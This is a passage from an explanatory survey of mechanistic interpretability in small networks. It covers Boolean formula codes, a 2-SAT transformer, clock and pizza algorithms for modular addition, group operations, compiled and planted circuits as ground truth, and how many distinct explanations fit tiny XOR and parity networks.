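| Inputs that are on | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Is either AND true? |
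|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_2$, $x_4$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | yes |
| $x_7$, $x_9$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| $x_2$, $x_7$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | no |

Neuron 2 responds to $x_2$ and $x_7$ exactly as it does to a real pair, a false signal called interference. A network that relied on neuron 2 alone would get the last row wrong, but the sum of the three neurons is 2 for a real pair and 1 for the mixed one, so a cut-off of 1.5 separates them. Interference grows as more ANDs share the layer, but longer codes that overlap in only a few neurons keep it small compared with the true signal.

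To see whether training produces such codes, Adler and colleagues trained a network with 16 inputs and 16 hidden neurons on a formula that joins eight ANDs with OR, with each input in exactly one AND. The weights looked disordered until they placed paired inputs side by side and kept only the neurons with positive output weights. On those neurons, the two inputs of each pair had almost identical weights. The code for "$x_3$ and $x_{11}$" had six neurons, all with the negative bias that an AND gate needs. Inputs 3 and 4, which belong to different ANDs, shared positive weights on only two neurons in this group.

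The neurons with negative output weights push the output away from "true". Their weights on the two inputs of a pair usually have opposite signs, so they respond when one input is on without the other, like one half of the XOR gate. If $x_3$ and $x_4$ are both on, one of these neurons cancels the mistaken support for "true" from the two shared neurons. If $x_3$ and $x_{11}$ are on, their opposite weights largely cancel, and that neuron has little or no activation.

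With 16 neurons for eight ANDs, the network had room to give each AND its own neuron. Adler and colleagues suspect that training produced overlapping codes instead because they can be arranged in many more ways. Bebchuk and Shavit (2026) studied similar networks in a follow-up, *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, and found that the arrangement depends partly on chance. They kept the largest quarter of one trained network's first-layer weights, reset them to their starting values and trained again. The retrained network reached 96.3% accuracy, close to the original 97.8%, but its codes were in quite different places.

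### Recovering the formula

Adler and colleagues describe their approach as analyzing the signs of weights, but the procedure that recovered whole formulas used the weights' sizes. It takes the absolute value of every first-layer weight, then matches each input with the other input whose absolute weights correlate most closely with its own. Ignoring signs makes sense because paired inputs have matching signs on some neurons and opposite signs on others. The researchers tested ten random formulas in each of several settings, and the procedure found almost every pair whenever the network had enough data to learn the formula well.

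This procedure assumes that the formula consists of pairs, so it finds which inputs belong together but not which operation joins them. The operation can be inferred from the biases, because an AND needs a negative bias, whereas $x_1+x_2$ works as an OR without any bias. Among neurons with positive output weights, the average bias was −0.61 in networks trained on ANDs and 0.008 in networks trained on a plain OR.

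The signs of the weights were enough to locate the codes in a different task, where the network had to say whether a string of 128 bits contained four 1s in a row. Adler and colleagues assigned a neuron to the code for a particular run if its output weight and its weights from those four positions were all positive. Each run had about 13 such neurons. They then replaced the network's output layer with a simple check of whether every neuron in some code was active enough. This check was wrong about 7% of the time, compared with about 1% for the network. It also found the exact positions of all the runs in 83% of cases, although training did not require the network to locate them. The codes therefore capture most of the computation, but the check's higher error rate means they leave some of it out.

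The most surprising formula was an AND of eight ORs, beginning "($x_3$ or $x_{11}$) and ($x_9$ or $x_{12}$)". Adler and colleagues expected the hidden layer to compute the ORs and the output to combine them. Instead, the hidden neurons used gates of the form $\mathrm{ReLU}(b-x_3-x_{11})$ to detect pairs in which both inputs were off, and any detection pushed the output towards "false". The network therefore computed "no pair has both inputs off", which is the same function by De Morgan's laws but decomposed differently.

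### When the codes no longer fit

Adler and colleagues also counted codes in networks trained on ANDs of four inputs, which they call clauses. They looked for neurons with a positive output weight and positive weights from all four inputs of a clause. If signs were random, one in 16 neurons with a positive output weight would match a given clause. About half the neurons in a network with 64 hidden neurons have positive output weights, so chance would give about two matches per clause. When the formula had four clauses, the trained networks had 14 per clause. The excess shrank as formulas grew. With 64 clauses, the pattern was between 1.7 and 2 times as common as in random weights, depending on layer size.

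A short calculation explains the decline. Let $j$ be the number of hidden neurons, $\ell$ the number of inputs and $k$ the number of clauses. About half the neurons have positive output weights, and about half of their input weights are positive, which leaves $j\ell/4$ weights for building codes. Each all-positive pattern uses four of them, so the average number of patterns per clause is at most about

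$$\frac{j\ell}{16k}.$$

With 32 neurons, 32 inputs and 32 clauses, this is 2, and the trained networks had almost exactly 2. In networks with 16, 32 and 64 hidden neurons, errors began to accumulate at around the point where the number of clauses reached the number of neurons. Adler and colleagues saw no sign that the networks had another method to fall back on.

The calculation is an estimate, since it ignores inputs that several clauses share. The researchers did not damage individual codes to see which answers changed, so the link between codes and errors is a correlation. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review of work on shared neurons, lists the paper as a preprint that has not been peer reviewed.

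A bigger limitation is that nearly all these networks have only one hidden layer. When the researchers added a linear layer before it that scrambled the inputs, the codes disappeared from the raw weights. The researchers knew the scrambling matrix, and when they multiplied the weights by it, the codes reappeared. In a deeper network, the earlier layers scramble the inputs and include ReLU, so no single matrix can undo the scrambling. Adler and colleagues outline a layer-by-layer procedure for this case but leave its main step unsolved.

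### A transformer that tests every assignment

In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025) analysed a two-layer transformer trained on 2-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false to a formula's variables makes the whole formula true. Each formula is an AND of clauses, and each clause joins two variables or negated variables with OR. For example, "($x_0$ or $x_1$) and ($x_1$ or not $x_2$)" is satisfiable because it is true when $x_0$ is true and $x_1$ and $x_2$ are false. The formulas had ten clauses and at most five variables. After training on 1.2 million of them, the network got 99.76% of new ones right.

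The usual efficient method treats each clause as an implication ("if $x_0$ is false, $x_1$ must be true") and looks for contradictions along chains of implications. Palumbo and colleagues found that the network does something cruder:

1. The first layer parses the formula. At the second variable of each clause, attention brings together the two halves of the clause.
2. The hidden neurons of the second layer evaluate the formula under different assignments. Five variables have 32 possible assignments.
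3. The output works as an OR. If any of these neurons is strongly active, the network answers "satisfiable".

Only 34 of the second layer's 512 hidden neurons have a noticeable effect on the answer, and all of them push it towards "satisfiable". Some respond to several assignments, and some become less active when a particular assignment satisfies the formula. Palumbo and colleagues therefore wrote two descriptions of these neurons. In the simpler one, a neuron is active if at least one assignment from a certain set satisfies the formula. The more complicated one uses a decision tree for each neuron and can include assignments that lower the neuron's activity.

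### Conditions for a valid interpretation

Palumbo and colleagues also proposed four conditions, which they call axioms, for judging such an account. They need one translation from the network's activations to the values in the account, such as a list of clauses, and another translation back. The conditions are:

- Prefix equivalence: after any number of steps, the network's translated state matches the state that the account reaches from the same input.
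- Component equivalence: if the account takes over the network's translated state and performs one step, the result matches the network's own next state.
- Prefix replaceability: if the account performs the first steps and the network finishes from the translated result, the final answer stays the same.
- Component replaceability: if the account performs only one step in the middle, the final answer stays the same.

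Small errors in each step can add up, so checking single steps isn't enough. The researchers ran the checks on new formulas. For each condition, the table gives the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for the percentage of formulas that violate it.

| Step | Prefix equivalence | Component equivalence | Prefix replaceability | Component replaceability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parse | under 0.01 | under 0.01 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
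| Evaluate (decision trees) | 18.2 | 18.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Evaluate (simple sets) | 30.9 | 30.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Final OR (after decision trees) | 1.3 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| Final OR (after simple sets) | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The simple sets predict the state of the hidden neurons much worse than the decision trees do, but they preserve the network's answers better. If the sets together cover all 32 assignments, an OR over them always gives the correct answer, so it differs from the network only on the 0.24% of formulas that the network gets wrong. Any other correct method of solving 2-SAT would agree with the network's answers equally often. Only the equivalence conditions show that the simple sets describe the network's internal computation less accurately than the trees do.

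The low replaceability figures for the evaluation step also depend on how the researchers translated their account back into activations. They counted a neuron as active above 0.5, but set it to 2 when they substituted their own values. Without this boost, the substitution changed 25% of answers with the decision trees and 13.5% with the simple sets. The evidence for the overall method is therefore strong, but the account of individual neurons is only approximate.

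### Addition by rotation

In modular addition, numbers wrap around as on a clock. Three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, so $10+3=1$ modulo 12. The usual method is to add the numbers and subtract 12 if the result is 12 or more. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes a network that used trigonometry instead.

They trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network turns each number into an angle and represents it by the cosine and sine of that angle. It then combines the two numbers with the identities

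$$\cos(A+B)=\cos A\cos B-\sin A\sin B,$$
$$\sin(A+B)=\sin A\cos B+\cos A\sin B.$$

On a clock face, each hour is 30°, so 10 is 300° and 3 is 90°. Their cosines are 0.5 and 0, and their sines are −0.87 and 1. The identities give

$$\cos(A+B)=0.5\times0-(-0.87)\times1=0.87,$$
$$\sin(A+B)=(-0.87)\times0+0.5\times1=0.5.$$

The angle with this cosine and sine is 30°, which is 1 o'clock. The calculation has no step to check whether the sum has passed 12, because a full turn around the circle leaves the cosine and sine the same.

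To choose an answer, the network scores each candidate $c$ by the cosine of the angle between $c$ and the sum. The correct answer always scores 1, but on one circle its neighbours score almost as high. The network therefore repeats the calculation with other step sizes, known as frequencies, and adds the scores. The table shows the effect of adding a second circle, on which each hour is 150°.

| Candidate answer to 10 + 3 | 30° per hour | 150° per hour | Total |
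|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 or 2 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 3 or 11 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 7 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The correct answer leads by only 0.13 with one circle and by 1 with two. The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed used five circles.

The matrix that maps the hidden neurons to the scores consists almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, and the remainder is less than 0.55% of its size. Along these directions, the cosine and sine of the sum explain between 93% and 98% of the variation in the hidden activations. When Nanda and colleagues kept only the ten directions, the network's error fell by half, and when they deleted those directions, it did worse than uniform guessing.

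The network fitted its training pairs early but did badly on new pairs until about 10,000 passes through the data. This delayed improvement is known as grokking. Nanda and colleagues measured how much of the performance depended on the five frequencies, and found that the trigonometric circuit started to form after about 1,400 passes. It was largely in place by 9,400, just before accuracy on new pairs rose sharply. During that period the network contained both memorised answers and a general method, though, as with sparse parities, the general method did not show in its accuracy. Accuracy on new pairs finally rose as weight decay, a penalty on large weights, removed the memorised answers.

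When Palumbo and colleagues applied their four conditions to this network, the trigonometric account passed with no mismatches, but they had to treat two intermediate states as equal whenever both had the same effect on later steps. When they instead rounded the intermediate values to one decimal place, equivalence failed completely at the step that computes the cosine and sine of the sum, so the account describes the method correctly but does not predict the exact numbers.

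### The clock and the pizza

The identities above multiply values from one number by values from the other. Attention can multiply, but ReLU neurons cannot do so directly. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied what happens without useful attention. They trained transformers to add modulo 59, some with ordinary attention and some with attention fixed at a constant value.

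Networks of both kinds put the numbers on circles and got every answer right. Those with ordinary attention tended to use the method above, which Zhong and colleagues call the clock. Those with constant attention used a different one, the pizza, which starts from the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. If each step is an angle $w$, the midpoint of $a$ and $b$ is

$$\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\;\Big(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\;\sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\Big).$$

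All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network only needs to identify that line. It can do this with absolute values, each of which two ReLU neurons can compute. This works because $|\cos t|-|\sin t|$ is roughly $\cos 2t$. For 10 and 3 on the clock face, the cosines add up to 0.5 and the sines to 0.134. Half the difference between their absolute values is 0.183, which approximates the cosine part of the answer. The same calculation with the axes turned by 45° gives 0.095 for the sine part. The point (0.183, 0.095) is at an angle of about 27°, and the nearest hour is 1, at 30°.

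The midpoint gets closer to the centre as the two numbers approach opposite sides of the circle. For exact opposites, such as 1 and 7 on a clock, the midpoint is the centre and contains no information about the sum. The pizza's score for each candidate is therefore the clock's score multiplied by $|\cos(w(a-b)/2)|$. Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the methods apart. When they kept only one circle in a network with constant attention, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its scores and the clock formula about 75%. Accuracy rose from 32.8% with one circle to 91.4% with three, because pairs that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

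A second test measures how slightly altering the vector for $a$ or $b$ changes the score. The pizza algorithm adds the two vectors first, so the same change to either one has the same effect. In the clock algorithm, the effect of changing $a$ depends on $b$. The similarity between the two effects was 99% in the constant-attention network and 33% in the ordinary one.

Zhong and colleagues then varied attention strength and network width, and found sharp transitions between the two methods. Neither the task nor perfect accuracy determines which method a network learns. The circles themselves may be more widespread. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found periodic features and trigonometric identities in an image-generating network that adds numbers shown as pictures.

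### From clocks to shuffles

Modular addition is an example of a group, which is a set with an operation that combines any two elements into an element of the same set. One element, the identity, leaves any element it is combined with unchanged, and every element has an inverse that undoes it. The 120 ways to shuffle five cards also form a group, but the result of combining two shuffles can depend on their order.

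*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) extends the account of modular addition to groups in general. In their account, the network represents each element by a matrix and combines two elements by multiplying their matrices. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations of a circle. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander and colleagues, 2023) proposes a different algorithm for the same kind of task, based on cosets. A coset is the set produced by combining one fixed element with every member of a smaller group inside the larger one. For instance, all the shuffles that move the second card to fifth place form a coset.

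Cosets are useful because they allow simple inferences. If one shuffle moves the first card to second place, and the next moves whatever is second to fifth place, then the two together move the first card to fifth place. Five such facts determine the whole shuffle. A network could detect them with AND-like neurons and add up their outputs.

The matrix and coset accounts can be hard to separate. Suppose we represent each shuffle by a five-by-five matrix of 0s and 1s that records which place each card moves to. The entry for "first to fifth" in the product of two matrices is the sum, over every middle place, of "first to middle" times "middle to fifth". Each term is an AND of two coset memberships, so with these matrices, multiplying and reasoning with cosets are the same calculation. Telling the accounts apart would require a case where they predict different activations.

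McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, looked for one algorithm behind the different solutions for addition. This was difficult partly because earlier studies had found many frequencies in plain layered networks and far fewer in transformers. One candidate for a common principle is the Chinese remainder theorem, by which several small remainders identify a larger number. On a 12-hour clock, for example, the only hour that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 3 and remainder 2 when divided by 4 is 10. But 59 and 113 are prime and have no smaller factors, so a network that adds modulo a prime could follow this principle only approximately. Wu and colleagues (2024) also tried to unify the accounts in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*.

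### Do the networks learn anything more general?

In *Can Neural Networks Learn Small Algebraic Worlds?* (January 2026), Kvinge, Aguilar and colleagues trained layered networks and transformers to combine the elements of various groups. They then tested whether the models had learned general facts about groups, rather than trying to find the exact algorithm, by looking for three ideas that a mathematician would use.

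The first idea was that order doesn't matter in addition. While still learning to add modulo 100, transformers gave the same answer to $a+b$ and $b+a$ more often than to two other sums with the same result. Their hidden activations were also more alike for the swapped pair. Kvinge and colleagues call each piece of evidence weak and the effect not robust. They also note that a transformer uses nearly the same vector for a number in either position, so its design already makes this symmetry more likely.

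They found no sign that the networks treat the identity element specially. Accuracy on sums such as $g+0$ followed overall accuracy, and no network could reliably work out $g+0$ for a number $g$ it had not seen in training. The second result is weak evidence, because each number had its own input unit, so the network could not tell which new number it was seeing, as in the equality tasks described earlier. A special rule for zero would also help little, since it would cover only 199 of the 10,000 sums modulo 100.

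The clearest positive result concerned subgroups, the smaller groups inside a group. For shuffles of five cards, one subgroup is the even shuffles, the half that can be produced by an even number of swaps. Kvinge and colleagues trained linear probes to detect whether both shuffles in a pair were even, and compared them with probes for random sets of the same size. The probes were generally much better at detecting the real subgroup, particularly in later layers. Training included no labels for even shuffles, but the distinction is useful for the task because the combination of two shuffles is odd exactly when one is odd and the other even, which is XOR.

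This result varied from one training run to another. Some accurate networks gave probe scores close to chance. In transformers trained on shuffles, the subgroup was detectable when training took more than 100 passes, but not when it finished within 20 to 50. The researchers suggest that slower training may lead to cleaner solutions.

### Whether this is logical structure

The clock method is a rule by the definition used here. It has variables (positions on several circles) and an operation (rotation), and it determines the answer for every pair. Its variables preserve the structure of addition, since adding 1 to either number always rotates the sum by the same angle on a given circle. A network that learned the method from 30% of the pairs could add the rest, which a lookup table could not do.

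The network is less like a rule of logic in how it reaches a decision. The schoolbook method gets the answer in one definite step, whereas the network adds up graded scores and picks the highest. A single circle in the pizza network is wrong about two out of three pairs, and the full network is right only because the circles make errors on different pairs. This resembles Rumelhart and McClelland's account of the past tense as the result of many small influences, except that here the influences add up to a function with no exceptions.

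The Boolean networks are closer to symbolic logic because the ANDs in their hidden layers are parts of the formula or of an equivalent one, even though no single neuron represents an AND. The 2-SAT transformer uses an inefficient algorithm instead of the textbook one, but its algorithm still has logical parts. It tries assignments until one works, which directly follows the definition of satisfiability.

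Probes and interchange interventions test only the decomposition the researcher has in mind. For modular addition, she would probably look for a variable that records whether the sum has passed 113, which neither the clock nor the pizza algorithm computes. Analysing the weights revealed variables that nobody had thought to look for, although more than one description may fit even a complete set of weights.

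Reading the computation from the weights takes a great deal of manual work on each small network, and the work may not carry over to the next one. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained passed a strict test for circular representations, as did between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a twisted curve and still answered every held-out pair correctly. Zhong and colleagues left the question of how these networks compute their answers for future study.

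## Checking the tests on networks whose full answer is known

A probe, a swap or a weight analysis can give the wrong answer about a trained network without anyone noticing, because nobody knows the right answer. Researchers can measure how often a test is wrong only by using networks they already understand. They can plant a rule at a known place in a network and check whether the test finds it, or they can use a network so small that a computer can try every candidate explanation and count how many pass the test.

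### Compiling a program into weights

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) created Tracr, a compiler that builds rules into a transformer without training it. Tracr takes a program in RASP, a small language for describing what transformers can compute, and produces the weights of a transformer that runs the program.

RASP has two kinds of instruction. An elementwise instruction computes a new value at each position from the values already there, and Tracr turns it into an MLP layer. A select-aggregate instruction picks, for each position, which positions to look at and averages a value over them, and Tracr turns it into an attention head. One example program computes what fraction of the letters so far are "x":

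| Letter | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it an x? | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fraction so far | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An MLP layer computes the middle row, and an attention head averages it to get the bottom row. The compiled network stores 14 numbers at each position. Twelve describe the input, one records whether that position holds an x, and one holds the fraction. A researcher testing a probe or a swap on this network therefore knows where the intermediate variable is and how the output depends on it.

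Compiled networks differ from trained ones in ways that could make a test look better than it is. Tracr gives every variable its own dimensions, whereas trained networks often spread variables over shared neurons. Most of a compiled network's weights and activations are also zero, so a search for the important parts may succeed by skipping the zeros. Lindner and colleagues partly addressed these differences by training a linear map that squeezes the variables into fewer dimensions, where the less important ones overlap, but parts of the network that were entirely zero remain zero.

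Tracr also implements a step from one category to another as a lookup table, so a compiled network computes the program's variables in order but may look up each one from the one before.

### Training a network to carry a given structure

In 2022, Geiger and colleagues introduced interchange intervention training, which gives a network a chosen causal structure through ordinary training. The experimenter assigns each variable of a rule to a part of the network. She then makes the same swaps in the rule and in the network, and training adjusts the weights to reduce

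$$\sum_{b,s}\mathrm{Loss}\big(\text{rule's answer after the swap},\ \text{network's answer after the swap}\big),$$

where $b$ and $s$ run over base and source inputs. Distributed alignment search keeps the network fixed and looks for a map to the rule. Interchange intervention training fixes the map and changes the network.

A network can satisfy this training and still use parts that the rule leaves out, as Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) show in *InterpBench*. In an example adapted from theirs, the rule is $3x+2$ and only the part $p$ should matter. The network computes $p=3x+2$, $q=x$ and $r=-x$, and outputs $p+q+r$. With a base input of 1 and a source input of 4, the swaps give:

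| Swap | $p$ | $q$ | $r$ | Output | Correct output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 1 | −1 | 5 | 5 |
| $p$ | 14 | 1 | −1 | 14 | 14 |
| $q$ | 5 | 4 | −1 | 8 | 5 |

Training swaps only $p$, so it never detects that $q$ and $r$ affect the output but cancel each other out. Gupta and colleagues therefore also swap the parts that have no role in the rule and penalise any change in the output. In networks trained without this penalty, swapping parts outside the planned circuit often changed the answer. With the penalty, swapping those parts had little effect, while swapping the planned parts had a large effect.

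They used the stricter training to build a benchmark of 86 small transformers. In 85 of them, the planted circuit comes from a compiled program. In the other, it is a simplified version of a circuit that researchers had described in the language model GPT-2 small for indirect object identification, the task of working out who receives something. For example, after "Anna and Tom sat down, and Tom passed the salt to", the model should continue with "Anna".

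The weights of these networks are distributed much like those of ordinarily trained networks, and circuit searches on them behave more like searches on trained networks than searches on compiled networks do. However, when Gupta and colleagues tested which parts mattered, the result depended on the method. Only the planned parts mattered when they replaced a part's activations with their average, but other parts mattered too when they set activations to zero. They note that many researchers distrust setting activations to zero because it can create states the network never normally has, but they accept that the planted circuits may not be entirely accurate.

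### What circuit searches recover and miss

A circuit search looks for a small subset of a network's parts and connections that reproduces a behaviour by itself. Gupta and colleagues compared several methods on 16 of their networks:

- ACDC removes connections one at a time and keeps those whose removal changes the output too much.
- Subnetwork probing learns which parts to keep by gradual adjustment, like ordinary training.
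- Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of removing each connection from gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes.
- EAP with integrated gradients averages those estimates over several intermediate points.

Gupta and colleagues scored each method by how well it ranked the planted connections above the others. ACDC did significantly better than subnetwork probing, and plain EAP did poorly. ACDC and EAP with integrated gradients did not differ significantly. The researchers took this to mean that the two are equally good, but with 16 networks, a moderate difference could easily have gone undetected.

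An earlier comparison, on circuits that people had worked out by hand, found no clear difference between ACDC and subnetwork probing, so the difference found on the planted circuits was new. But the benchmark may be unfair to subnetwork probing and plain EAP, which both rely on gradients. Gradients in the planted networks were very small, perhaps because training continued until every swap in the validation set gave the right answer, which ordinary training does not do.

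More recent figures come from language models, where the standard of comparison is weaker. *CircuitKIT* (2026) tested six methods on GPT-2 small's indirect-object task. The three methods in the EAP family fully recovered the behaviour by one measure, but found only 60% to 67% of the attention heads in the circuit that researchers described by hand. Another method found none of those heads, because twelve of the fifteen components it selected were MLP layers. Researchers inferred the hand-described circuit rather than building it into the model, so a mismatch could mean that the search was wrong, that the description was wrong or that several circuits can produce the behaviour.

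Search methods usually score a circuit by its faithfulness, which is how well it reproduces the network's behaviour when the rest of the network is disabled. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared faithfulness scores with the circuits' behaviour on held-out data, using 1,680 outputs from four search methods on fourteen tasks. The circuit with the higher faithfulness score sometimes did worse on held-out data, even when the two circuits compared were the same size and came from the same method. On one task, the reference circuit scored only 34% on held-out data and several methods found circuits that did better, so the reference is not always a reliable target.

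*MIB* (2025), a public benchmark with a leaderboard, is meant to make such comparisons less arbitrary by measuring faithfulness across many circuit sizes instead of one. In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), the teams that did especially well at finding circuits combined several methods or discarded parts whose estimated importance was unstable. Both strategies reduce noise in the search, but neither helps if the wrong circuit gets a higher faithfulness score than the right one.

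### Telling planted algorithms apart

Planted rules can also show whether a test distinguishes different ways of doing the same task. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) hard-coded six algorithms as transformers that decide whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. Four sort the numbers and check the result, and two look for duplicates by counting. They then used the InterpBench training technique to make 100 variants of each, giving 600 networks, all at least 96% accurate.

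Their test compares two networks without needing a description of either one's algorithm. It makes a variant of one network by altering parts that don't matter to the behaviour, then checks whether the variant's activations are closer to those of the original or to those of the other network. Two sets of activations are close if a linear map turns one into the other with little error. If the two networks share an algorithm, both outcomes should be equally common, and the score is 1. If a variant is always closer to its own original, the score is 0.

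Networks with the same planted algorithm scored high. The four sorting algorithms averaged 0.43 when compared with one another but only 0.01 with the counting ones, so the score also reflects how closely related two algorithms are. To make variants of an ordinary network, the experimenter would first have to know which parts don't matter, usually from a circuit search. An error in that search would carry over to the comparison.

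### Every explanation of a small XOR network

A planted rule shows whether a test accepts the true explanation, but the test may also accept false ones. Wen and colleagues gave an early warning of this in 2023, when they studied transformers trained on brackets nested to a limited depth. They proved that one layer's attention pattern can be almost random in a network that still solves the task, and found that ordinary training can reach very different solutions.

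Méloux, Portet and colleagues counted the accepted explanations directly in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025). They trained a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons and one output until it computed XOR perfectly. The network has 18 connections, so a computer can examine every part of it. They searched for explanations in two directions.

The circuit-first search starts from the network:

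1. Take each possible subnetwork, delete everything else and run it on XOR.
2. Keep the subnetworks that make no errors, which Méloux and colleagues call perfect circuits.
3. For each neuron in a perfect circuit, find every cut-off that makes "above the cut-off" match a logic gate applied to the previous layer's labels.
4. Count the complete sets of labels that end in XOR.

This search found 85 perfect circuits, with an average of 535.8 sets of labels each, or 45,543 in total.

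The algorithm-first search starts from a formula for XOR. It assigns the formula's intermediate variables to groups of neurons in every possible way and keeps the assignments that achieve 100% interchange-intervention accuracy. Méloux and colleagues tried only two formulas, and both had assignments that met this standard. Together they had 159, even counting only those that could not be reduced to a simpler one.

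### Two formulas on the same neurons

These totals include explanations that differ in very different degrees. In another XOR network that Méloux and colleagues describe in detail, four out of 56 possible formulas had perfect assignments. Two of them are:

- "at least one input is on, and not both";
- "it is not the case that both are on or neither is on".

The formulas fit the same pair of neurons. One neuron stands for "at least one" in the first formula and for "neither" in the second, so these two differ only in which activations count as true. The other two add a redundant step to these. All four therefore describe a network that computes "at least one" and "both" and combines them, and they differ mostly in wording.

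Some disagreements are more serious. In one circuit from the same network, 24 sets of labels were consistent. Half of them had one neuron as "not both" and its neighbour as "neither", and the other half had these two labels swapped.

A small hand-built network shows how this can happen. Let

$$u=\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b),\qquad v=\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-\tfrac12),\qquad \text{output}=3u-4v.$$

| a | b | $u$ | $v$ | Output |
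|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |

Each neuron has three levels, so there are two places to cut it. If we cut $u$ at 0.5 and $v$ at 1, then $u$ means "at least one" and $v$ means "both", and the output is "$u$ and not $v$". If we cut $u$ at 1.5 and $v$ at 0.25, the meanings swap and the output is "$v$ and not $u$". Both readings give the correct output on all four inputs.

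We can tell the two readings apart by running the network on the base input (0,1) with $u=2$ copied from the source input (1,1). If $u$ means "at least one", its truth value hasn't changed, so the answer should still be true. If $u$ means "both", the answer should become false. The output is $3\times2-4\times0.5=4$, which is true, so the "both" reading is wrong. The "at least one" reading predicts the right answer after every possible swap.

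The circuit-first search did not test its labels with swaps, so most of the 45,543 readings passed a weaker test than the 159 assignments did, and some might fail a swap. The 159 assignments are harder to dismiss, but they too may include relabelled or redundant versions of one computation.

### How the count changes with size and training

Méloux and colleagues repeated the searches on many networks. As the width of the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose sharply in both searches:

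| Search | Two neurons per layer | Five neurons per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit-first | 38 | 910,000 |
| Algorithm-first | 8 | 3,700 |

They left out networks in which a search found nothing. In the circuit-first search, they also skipped the largest circuits to save time, so the counts from that search are lower bounds. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect assignment, and none had exactly one labelled circuit.

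With three neurons per layer, the count fell as the number of gates trained at once rose from one to four, and did not change significantly after that. This suggests that some of the ambiguity comes from spare capacity, since a network trained on more gates has fewer neurons left over to duplicate a computation or play no part in it.

More careful training removed little of the ambiguity. Training longer, until the error was extremely small, modestly reduced the number of formulas that fitted. Adding noise to the inputs cut the average number of perfect circuits from 52.3 to 28.6 but raised the number of readings per circuit from about 2,270 to 16,400. Even some untrained networks that happened to compute a gate had several explanations.

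A full search is impossible in larger networks, so Méloux and colleagues searched part of one. They trained a much bigger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Each of these could be combined with any valid circuit for the earlier layers, so a larger network doesn't automatically have a unique circuit.

### Parity circuits of different sizes

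Separately trained networks can also differ from one another. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 recurrent networks to report, after each bit, whether the number of 1s so far was odd. Each network had six hidden units, and all 30 reached 100% accuracy on sequences of six bits.

To find which units carried the parity, He and colleagues let a network read three bits, replaced the values of some hidden units with the values they had after a different three bits, and then let the network read three more. Suppose the network reads 110, which is even, and the replacement values come from 100, which is odd. If it then reads 010, which adds one more 1, the replacement should change its answer from "odd" to "even".

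Every set of units was tested on all 512 combinations of bits. The smallest set that worked more than 90% of the time had two units in ten networks, three units in nineteen networks and four units in one network.

This is clear evidence that perfect accuracy does not determine how many units carry the variable. It is weaker evidence that the networks use different algorithms, because the size of the smallest set depends on the cut-off. During training, the best set of three units in one network rose from just below the 90% cut-off to just above it, so the measured size dropped from four to three, although the network's computation may have hardly changed.

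### What a finite experiment can certify

He and colleagues also worked out how many interventions it takes to establish a claim about a network's inner workings. For any claim, some possible mechanisms would make it false. Let $D^*$ be the average amount of information that one trial provides for telling the actual mechanism apart from the closest of these, with the best choice of trials. To establish the claim with at most a probability $\alpha$ of wrongly asserting it, an experimenter needs on average at least

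$$\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{D^*}$$

trials. If $D^*$ is zero, no number of trials is enough.

He and colleagues gave a precise example of the weakness of behavioural evidence. They constructed a recurrent network and a simple chain of units that have exactly the same input-output relation at a certain delay. An experimenter who only sets the input and reads the output at that delay cannot tell which system she has. If she also records one internal unit, about 17 trials give odds of 20 to 1 on which system it is.

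A test also needs more swaps when the true rate is close to the cut-off. Halving the distance between them roughly quadruples the minimum number. Suppose the claim is that a given set of units works more than 90% of the time, and $\alpha$ is 5%. The formula gives a minimum of about 1,260 swaps if the true rate is 92%, and about 5,230 if it is 91%.

Finding one pair of units that works is enough to show that two units can be sufficient. A claim about the exact size of a circuit also requires evidence against every smaller set, so it takes much more work to support. Even then, it establishes only that certain units are sufficient to carry a variable, not how the network computes it.

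### When different circuits amount to one mechanism

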